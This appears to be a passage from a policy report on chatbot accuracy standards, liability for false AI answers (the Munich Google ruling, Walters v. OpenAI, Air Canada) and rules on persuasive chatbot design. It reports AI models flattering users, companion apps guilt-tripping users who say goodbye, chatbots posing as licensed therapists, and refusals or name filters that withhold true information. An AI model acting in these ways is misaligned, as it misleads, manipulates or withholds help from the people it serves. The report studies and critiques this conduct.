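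The democratic part of the proposal suits some questions much better than others. A public panel could usefully discuss whose accounts a chatbot should include when it describes a civil war, but it should not set the safe dose of a blood pressure drug. Wachter and colleagues say the main danger of chatbots is that they turn truth into a matter of frequency and majority opinion, and a badly run consultation could do the same. The proposal leaves open who would take part and what would happen if they disagreed.

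The breadth of the definition is also a problem. Almost any short answer leaves out something that somebody considers vital, and Wachter and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about whether a given answer is careless speech. That disagreement is acceptable for a research concept, but a provider facing a fine needs to know in advance what to avoid.

### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues worry that regulators who concentrate on accuracy could make some harms worse. They call this the accuracy paradox. They object to treating accuracy as the main measure of safety, not to making chatbots more accurate.

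Li and colleagues argue that as a chatbot's average score rises, people assume that each answer is right and stop checking, so the remaining errors mislead more of them. They say that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would cause serious difficulty in law or medicine, because users could not tell which answers were wrong.

This effect is real but limited, because people cannot rely on more than 100% of wrong answers. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on roughly two thirds of confident answers. If people already rely on two thirds of wrong answers, cutting errors by more than a third would leave fewer people misled, even if everyone stopped checking.

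However, the calculation assumes that people keep asking the same questions. Someone who has learned to trust a chatbot with recipes may start asking it about medicines, where a mistake does far more harm. Li and colleagues cite research in which workers with more confidence in AI thought less critically about its output, but this finding doesn't show how much harm resulted.

Their stronger argument concerns answers that are misleading but "not inaccurate". Users reported that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such recommendations to hallucination. Whatever the cause, an answer could give a product's correct name, price and link, and so pass an accuracy test, while steering the user towards a purchase. Purpose disclosure addresses this better than an accuracy standard.

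Li and colleagues also fear that accuracy rules would narrow the range of views people encounter. Many questions in politics, history and ethics have no agreed answer, and a provider worried about penalties might have its chatbot repeat the mainstream view on these. Testing one question at a time also misses what happens in long conversations, where a chatbot may drift towards agreeing with the user.

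These objections apply more to a target score than to the duty Wachter and colleagues propose, since careless speech already includes omissions and one-sidedness. But those faults are hard to count, so a standard broad enough to cover them depends on judgment. A regulator can measure a narrower standard, but neither kind replaces the other.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Even a narrow standard needs a good test, and most of the usual tests are seriously flawed because they reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should guess, since a guess might earn a point and cannot lose one. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

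"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Providers use such scores to choose and improve their models, which favours models that guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek's V3 model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

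Some of the pressure to guess comes from earlier in training. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays don't follow a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. Later training could teach it to abstain on these, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, even though accuracy will never reach 100%. But Wachter and colleagues consider careless speech an inevitable result of how these models work. Both can be right, because a chatbot that abstained whenever it was unsure could avoid most false statements and still give incomplete or one-sided answers.

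Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, *t*, and scoring it as follows:

right answer = 1; abstention = 0; wrong answer = −t ÷ (1 − t)

If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9.

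Suppose two models are each asked the same number of questions, 100. Model A answers them all and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Model B gets 66 right and 4 wrong, and doesn't answer the other 30.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 80 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 60 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 3 points | 20 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | −100 | 30 |

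Model A gives 14 more right answers than Model B and 16 more wrong ones, so it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 14/16 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.47.

Real models show the same pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same team tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, using the 4,326 difficult questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Without the safeguard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right and, judging by its published scores, about 28% wrong. With it, the model got 61% right and about 9% wrong. A provider that adopted the safeguard would remove two thirds of the errors but score ten points lower on an ordinary accuracy ranking.

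Such a ranking would also place OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, above the company's GPT-5-mini, which answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini abstained on the other 63.2%. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score had come from abstaining more often.

### Choosing the threshold

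Under this scoring rule, the penalty for a wrong answer is the number of right answers needed to make up for it. For users, this is the ratio of harm to benefit, which determines whether a warning is worthwhile. If a wrong answer about a medicine does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 0.9. If the harm from a bad soup recipe is half the benefit of a good one, the threshold should be a third.

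Choosing *t* is therefore a policy decision about users' losses, and computer science can't settle it. Doctors can estimate the harm from a wrong dose, but someone still has to weigh that harm against the interests of people who would go without an answer. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, which varies with the question, the product and the people using it. They would accept a fairly arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. An arbitrary threshold is good enough for comparing models, but a legal threshold could determine which products stay on the market.

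A test that leaves out abstention still sets a threshold, at zero, and so treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked no answer above a wrong one but did not specify by how much.

A regulator can publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let anyone calculate a score for the threshold that suits them. A hospital might use 0.9 and a cookery website 0.3.

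### What a regulator could measure

Those three shares should be the core of any test, but each is easy to manipulate when used alone, as are the other obvious measures.

| Measure | What it tells users | How a provider could get a good result from a poor chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | How often the chatbot helps | Have it guess whenever it is unsure |
| Share answered wrongly | How often it misleads | Have it decline most questions |
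| Share of citations that support the claim | Whether they can check the answer | Have it cite poor pages that agree with it |
| Match between stated confidence and results | Whether a confidence score means anything | Have it state low confidence in answers that are usually wrong |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of questions a model answers, from the error rate among those answers. Model A answers every question and gets 20% wrong, while Model B answers 70% of questions and gets 5.7% of those wrong (4 of 70). A regulator needs both figures. It also needs to measure accuracy separately from citations, since Google's well-supported health summaries were no more accurate than its poorly supported ones.

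To test whether a chatbot's stated confidence is accurate, a regulator can group its answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of answers in each group that were right. If only 70% of the answers marked "90% confident" are right, the gap is 20 points. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports average gaps of 16 to 27 points for the confidence that four models stated in words, compared with 3 to 11 points for a measure the researchers had recalibrated. Providers could therefore display much more accurate confidence scores than a model gives when asked how sure it is. But a chatbot with a small gap can still hallucinate often. If it was always wrong and always said it had no confidence in its answer, it would have no gap.

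A regulator could also test whether a chatbot becomes more cautious when told that errors carry a heavy penalty. The four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, they all scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, so saying "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

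Smaller models can look cautious because of a prompt's wording rather than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 points instead of rising. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether it responds to the threshold, and which questions it answers.

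Better training may help, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train one model to follow any threshold failed. A law requiring models to do so would be premature.

### A number, a duty of care or published results

The simplest accuracy standard would be a numerical limit, such as no more than 5% wrong on a set of health questions. Model B would meet this limit if the rule counted errors as a share of all the questions (4%), but not if it counted them as a share of the questions the model answered (5.7%).

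The size of the test matters too. If 4 out of 100 answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to almost 10%. Estimating the rate to within about one percentage point takes roughly 1,500 questions, and a regulator would need that many for each subject. It would also have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, because a model trained on them can do well from memory.

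A numerical limit on errors makes most sense for a product with a narrow purpose, agreed answers and serious consequences when it is wrong, such as a chatbot sold to hospitals for checking drug doses. For a general assistant, a single limit would be too strict for questions about recipes or too lax for questions about medicines.

Under a duty of reasonable care, a provider would be at fault if it failed to take the precautions that a careful company would. These might include testing the chatbot on health questions before release, training it to abstain when unsure, and correcting errors that people report. Such a duty can demand more care when the stakes are higher and cover omissions that an accuracy score would miss. But providers would not know exactly what it required until regulators or courts had decided some cases, and they might do only enough to look careful. DeepSeek's undertakings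 in Italy show this risk, because they require the company to report on its efforts but not to reduce its errors.

An outside body could test the most widely used chatbots every few months and publish the results separately for medicine, law, finance and other subjects. Hospitals, employers and journalists would read the results, though few users would. The results would also strengthen a duty of care, because a provider that had seen its chatbot fail questions about children's medicines could hardly claim that doing nothing was reasonable.

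Results need to be reported separately for each subject because a chatbot that is reliable in one may not be reliable in another. Moon tested an outside check that withheld a model's answer when the model's recalibrated confidence was too low. When he tuned the check on one set of quiz questions and applied it to another, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

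Publishing accuracy results doesn't take a bad product off the market, and a provider could turn a good result into an advertisement. Li and colleagues warn that showing people accuracy figures can make them trust a chatbot too much. "Wrong on 1 in 25 questions about medicines, including some about doses" would be a safer summary than "96% accurate", which also miscounts abstentions as right answers.

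For general chatbots, published results backed by a duty of care look better than a numerical limit because they give providers a reason to reduce errors without requiring a regulator to choose one threshold for everybody.

### Refusals, lost help and small developers

The easiest way to meet a limit on errors is to refuse to answer. This might take little effort, since one added line made small models in Moon's experiment abstain on nine questions in ten. Any limit on wrong answers would therefore also need a minimum share of questions that a chatbot must answer.

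The scoring rule counts an abstention as zero, but its real effect depends on what the person does next. After reading "I don't know", they may be better off if they phone a pharmacist but worse off if they turn to an unreliable website. To be useful, a chatbot that abstains would explain what is uncertain and suggest where to find out. A regulator could check for this by having people read a sample of the abstentions.

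Chatbots would probably refuse contested and new questions most often. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, for example, scientists may not yet agree on how it spreads, but that is when people most want to know what scientists think. If the test counted only settled answers as right, a provider would have good reason to keep its chatbot silent. Wachter and colleagues point out that refusals can distort knowledge too, since a chatbot that will not discuss historical violence against an ethnic group helps to erase that history. On unsettled questions, a regulator could check whether the chatbot represents the main positions fairly, supports them with sources and says what remains unknown, but it should not score the conclusion.

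The burden on small developers depends on who pays for the tests. Running the whole experiment on the four leading models cost $2,778.56, which most companies could afford. But SimpleQA's questions already existed and have short answers that software can grade. Writing new medical questions and having doctors check the grading would cost far more, so a public body should pay for that work and let small developers use the results.

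Exempting small developers altogether would leave out some of the least reliable models. When Moon told his small models to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right. A numerical limit on errors would be too strict, because it could ban a model that is poor at trivia but good at rewording letters. A small developer could instead choose which subjects its chatbot is for, have it tested on those, and tell users plainly that nobody has tested it on medicine or law.

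## Making companies liable for false answers

Liability applies after someone shows a court that a particular answer harmed them, whereas an accuracy standard applies before anyone is hurt and covers a chatbot's answers as a whole. The court decides whether that answer was false and whether the company is liable for the harm, so it doesn't have to decide how often a chatbot may be wrong. Most victims never sue, but a company that expects to pay damages for some of its errors still has a reason to prevent them, and it can choose how to do so.

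### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscription traps, billing people who had already paid and changing its name to avoid recognition.

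The software had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by letter and e-mail on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Eight days later, a search still produced much the same text. On 28 May, Munich's Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order was interim and awarded no compensation.

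German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, liable only if they ignored notice of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words, under headings that no source used. Above all, it linked the publishers to companies that none of the cited pages connected with them. Google alone controlled the software, and could have compared the text with its sources. The court added that people can use the internet well without AI summaries, so the old reason for protecting search engines did not apply. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* points to a further reason. The cited websites had never made the false claims, so if Google had been protected, the publishers would have had nobody to sue.

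Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it. German press law already applies this rule to newspapers, which are liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside is accurate, because many people read only the front page. The court also said that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

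The court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have helped Google. According to the judgment, the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and further explanation appeared only if the user clicked on a three-dot symbol. The ruling therefore settles less about warnings than some reports suggest. PPC Land, for example, reported that the court found a label identifying the text as AI-generated was not enough.

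It also did not decide whether a company must check an answer before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained twice. Once notified, however, Google had to do more than correct obvious violations.

The publishers won only in part. Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, and could not do so with customer reviews. The court considered an alleged link to a debt collector less damaging, so the publishers had to prove that this claim was false, and they failed.

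Google said it would appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). The company repeated in a statement the argument the court had just rejected, that people can "dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

### Other German decisions

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over Google's answer to a search for "scent twins", perfumes that imitate well-known brands (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the court rejected the claims because users understand such answers as summaries of other people's websites. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin court was deciding whether the text was Google's own commercial communication, while the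 Munich court was deciding whether Google was liable for a false accusation.

In September a court in Aachen followed the Munich court. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how a doctor found that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in full paragraphs, had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google that day, and Google declined to act. Less than four weeks later, the court banned three versions of the text. It said that Google would have learned the claims were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. But asking the AI is an unreliable way to investigate a complaint, as the American lawyers discovered when ChatGPT confirmed court cases it had invented. It is safer to compare the text with its sources, as the Munich court suggested.

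In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That overlooks the Berlin ruling, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, because the overview in that case was not false. The Hamm case may do more to resolve the question, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

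### Cases in the United States and Canada

An American who sues for defamation usually has to prove more than the Munich publishers did. The German court could order Google to stop without finding it negligent. In the United States, a private person generally has to show at least negligence, and a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

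*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard it can be to hold a company liable for a false answer. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. First, the court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own experience of its errors. Second, it found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and it credited OpenAI with working to reduce errors and warn users. Third, it found that Walters had suffered no loss, because the journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it. The case therefore offers little guidance on how a court would rule if a reader had believed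 the answer and an employer or customer had acted on it.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). He believed it, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission."

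Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and had carelessly given him false information, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages. The decision came from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts.

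Several larger cases are still open. In one, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for $15 million over false statements by its AI. Google tried and failed to end the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational" because it relies on what Google's own chatbot allegedly revealed about the company. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence, since it may also be a hallucination.

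A record of ignored complaints would be better evidence. James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that false statements continued until late September, long after he had told Google about them. He has yet to prove any of this. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because its summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

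### What a disclaimer should count for

A warning helped OpenAI in a Georgia case, but so did the fact that the only known reader had doubted the answer. If a general warning were a complete defence, a company could avoid liability with a line of text that barely changes how people use its chatbot, and would have little reason to reduce errors.

Disclaimers make even less sense as a defence when the answer is about the person or company suing. The Munich publishers never agreed to Google's terms and could not make strangers click on the links. A court should ask whether the warning would have led the actual reader to doubt this answer. "I could not confirm that these two companies are connected" might do that, but "AI can make mistakes" probably would not.

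### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Who can bring it | What they generally have to prove | Effect of a general warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The person or company the answer is about | A false, damaging statement that reached someone else and, in the United States, fault | May show that readers did not take the answer as fact |
| Negligence | Someone who suffered harm because of the answer | A duty of care, carelessness, and a loss that resulted | Counts as one precaution among several |
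| Consumer law | A customer, a regulator or, in some countries, a consumer group | A misleading statement or omission likely to affect a choice | May cure an omission, but not a false promise |
| Strict product liability | Someone a defective product has injured | A defect that caused the injury | May answer a complaint about missing warnings, but not always one about unsafe design |

Consumer law can reach companies that no individual would sue, as it did in the Italian warning cases. Competitors may also have a claim. *Lawsuit against Google AI*, from heise online, explains that the Frankfurt court treated false AI answers as a possible obstruction of competition.

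Under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots. The bill entered the state Assembly on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* by EPIC, a privacy group. As of 9 November it had not become law. Supporters say it follows a model bill that EPIC wrote with two other organisations.

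The hard part is deciding what counts as a defect. If every harmful false answer is one, the provider must compensate users even for mistakes that no known method could have prevented. If a defect means a design that the provider could have made safer at reasonable cost, the rule comes close to negligence.

American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court distinguished the book as a physical object from the ideas in it. Unlike a book, a chatbot composes a new answer for one person's circumstances. That is a good argument for a duty of care but a weaker one for liability without fault.

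The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but its preamble says that information is not one. Courts in the EU will also have to decide whether a wrong dose given by a chatbot counts as software or as information. Even if the directive applies, it covers physical injury and property damage but not harm to reputation.

### Working out reasonable care

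Negligence needs a test of which precautions a company should have taken. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known one in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose from its moorings. A precaution is due when:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

If the precaution removes only part of the risk, the right-hand side counts only the harm it would prevent.

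Suppose people ask a chatbot two million questions a year about combining medicines. In this invented example, 1% of the answers are dangerously wrong, users rely on half of those, and relying on one causes an injury 1% of the time. The chance of injury is then one in 20,000 per question (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01). If the average injury costs $40,000, the expected loss is $2 per question, or $4 million a year.

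The provider could check each answer against a database of drug interactions for 75 cents per question. If this prevented 60% of the injuries, it would reduce the expected harm by $1.20 per question, so a careful provider would do it. The provider would not also have to pay a pharmacist $3 to read each answer, because the remaining expected harm is 80 cents per question.

The cost of the database check should include the value of any correct answers it blocks. If it blocked correct answers to 2% of questions, and each answer was worth $10 to the user, its cost would rise by 20 cents to 95 cents per question. The check would still be justified, but it wouldn't be if a correct answer were worth more than $22.50, perhaps because many users had no pharmacist to ask.

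A lawsuit may test how courts apply this reasoning. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. To win on negligence, he would have to show that OpenAI failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have led him to see a doctor sooner.

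The formula also explains why a complaint matters. Google cannot have a person investigate every summary before showing it. But once the Munich publishers had identified a particular text and explained what was wrong, it was much more likely to be false, and Google could check it by reading a few web pages. A duty to investigate after notice therefore requires little work and is well targeted for false statements about named people. It does little for the man with the painkiller, who cannot report an error he has not noticed, so for medical advice the duty has to begin before anyone complains.

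### The case for accountability

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that a company should be responsible for its AI as it would be for its staff. They say Google would be liable for inaccuracies in its summaries if human writers produced them, and that excusing the same mistakes when software makes them would reward companies for replacing people with less reliable machines. They accept that some AI lawyers and doctors might then become unprofitable, and say they are "OK with this outcome".

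The comparison with staff is persuasive, but it supports less liability than its proponents suggest. The law doesn't make companies pay for every mistake their employees make. A doctor's mistake is malpractice only if it falls below the standard of a competent doctor, and the publisher of the mushroom guide was not liable. Treating chatbots like people would mostly mean liability for carelessness. Courts should also consider what users would lose if a medical chatbot shut down.

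Schneier and Sanders also overstate the scale of the problem. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second by applying a 10% error rate to more than five trillion searches a year. Like the press coverage of Oumi's study, they assume that the error rate on test questions applies to ordinary searches. They also assume that every search produces a summary.

A better argument for liability is that companies can often prevent errors more easily than users can. One database check protects everyone who asks a chatbot about medicines, who would otherwise each have to phone a pharmacist. Liability works best when it falls on whichever company could most easily have caught the error, which isn't always the one that built the model. Air Canada, for example, knew its own refund rules and could have tested its chatbot on them more easily than an outside developer could.

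### Harm without a claimant, small firms and silence

Liability deters errors only if enough victims sue. In the medicines example, if courts made the provider pay for just 5% of the losses, it would owe an average of 10 cents per question. The database check would reduce that by 6 cents but cost 75 cents, so a provider that cared only about money would not run it. The check would pay for itself only if the provider had to cover more than 62.5% of the losses (0.75 ÷ 1.20).

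Many victims never learn that an answer was wrong, and few would go to court over $30. The slow damage to shared knowledge that worries Wachter and colleagues has no obvious claimant. False answers are also hard to prove, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time. A rule that let users download a dated record of their conversations would make proof easier. Regulators or consumer groups could bring cases over small losses that many people share. Published accuracy tests would still be needed for errors that nobody reports.

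Making companies pay damages may also favour large firms. A company with few users should cause less harm and pay less compensation, but a lawsuit can be expensive to defend however small the company is. Google can afford the legal fees, but they might bankrupt a five-person developer even if it won. Legislators could reduce this risk by having courts presume that a developer was careful if it had tested its chatbot on the subjects it was sold for and had dealt promptly with complaints. Claimants could still try to show otherwise.

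The most serious objection is that companies will make their chatbots say less. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that cautious systems will stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others. Similarly, in late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain people's names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after it falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a filter also hides true information and affects everyone else with the same name.

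Courts can give companies less reason to withhold answers by accepting a correction as a sufficient remedy. Before the Munich court ruled, the same search had begun to produce a different overview, which told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

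## Limiting flattery, simulated emotion and other persuasive design

Accuracy standards and defamation law don't stop a chatbot from agreeing with people, seeming to care about them or making them feel guilty about leaving. Purpose disclosure doesn't cover such behaviour either, unless somebody chose it. Lawmakers have therefore begun to restrict persuasive design, mostly in companion chatbots and mostly for children.

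### How the features arise and what they do

Sycophancy usually comes from the stage of training that uses people's ratings, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but trials with users went well and the company released it.

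*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In one of them, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, which suggests that competition for users will not eliminate sycophancy. The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, not what people later did.

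A chatbot's simulated feelings can come from training text full of people expressing their own, or from company instructions that give it a caring personality. Warmth may make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Retraining models to sound colder did not have this effect. A provider might avoid the problem with better training, but the warm models did worst with the people most likely to want a comforting chatbot.

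In *Concepts in AI Governance*, Berrick and Gray (2025) distinguish a chatbot's personality from personalisation, which adapts the chatbot to one user. Much personalisation depends on memory. The software saves facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. This spares users from repeating themselves, but it also gives the model information about what they would like to hear. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that a stored profile of the user tended to increase agreement most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

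Some companion apps also try to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that the user was about to miss something. In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to give up the app. A company that measures only minutes of use would miss that greater risk of losing users. The effect on belief is less direct, though a user who feels guilty about leaving has started to treat the software as something that can suffer.

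A companion that claims to be a licensed therapist misleads people more directly, because laypeople reasonably treat a licence as evidence of expertise. Whoever wrote the character may have included the claim, or the model may make it while continuing a role-play the way a therapist in its training text would. Tuning a model for persuasion is more deliberate, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues it made even a small model more persuasive.

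### The European ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A technique materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for a missing identity notice.

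The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published the same month, interpret the first part of this test broadly. Either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough, so a provider need not have intended to manipulate anyone. The guidelines recognise that a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly. Sycophancy could therefore meet this part of the test even if no one intended it. Open persuasion that gives people relevant information and leaves them free to decide is lawful.

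The harm condition is much harder to meet. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, the assessment depends on the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, and on the person's vulnerability. Small harms can add up. One of the Commission's examples is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users into dangerous habits, such as exercising to excess without rest or water, and some are likely to follow the advice and fall seriously ill.

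If a woman says good night to her companion app, reads that it will be lonely without her and stays for another ten minutes, the reply is manipulative and has changed what she did, but ten minutes is not a significant harm. If this happened every night until she lost sleep and saw less of her friends, a regulator might have a case, but it would have to show that the replies caused the change rather than her existing loneliness. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, although an isolated person's circumstances might count as a social situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, so most everyday flattery and guilt-tripping falls outside both bans.

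### Twelve American laws

The United States has no federal equivalent, but twelve states had passed laws by the beginning of September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

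Most of the laws cover chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts business tools and other narrow products, such as video game characters.

All twelve require an AI notice and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The timing of the notices varies. In Connecticut, a company whose companion could pass for human must either keep the notice on screen or repeat it every hour for children and every three hours for adults. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports the same intervals in Washington and Georgia, and suggests that companies may find it simpler to give everyone the children's version.

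Ten of the twelve set stricter rules for minors. These generally require companies to block sexual content, avoid rewards and other tricks that prolong use, prevent emotional manipulation and give parents some control. Most apply when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is under 18. Colorado's law also requires companies to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods from January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1263* (2026). It restricts statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence, according to the General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. Draft rules filed in August would keep the AI notice visible to minors throughout any on-screen chat, MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports.

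Several of the laws stop chatbots posing as mental health professionals, and at least eight other state laws deal only with chatbots for mental health. Colorado adds other licensed professions, including dietitians and lawyers. These limits are among the easiest to defend, because software either has a licence or it doesn't, and honest developers lose nothing by not claiming one. But a chatbot that claims no credentials can still give the same advice in the same confident tone, and that advice may do more harm than a false title. Connecticut goes further for minors. A companion chatbot may offer them mental health services only if it is designed for that purpose, its developers follow clinical best practices and it states at the start of each conversation that it is not a licensed professional.

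### Reasonable measures and capability

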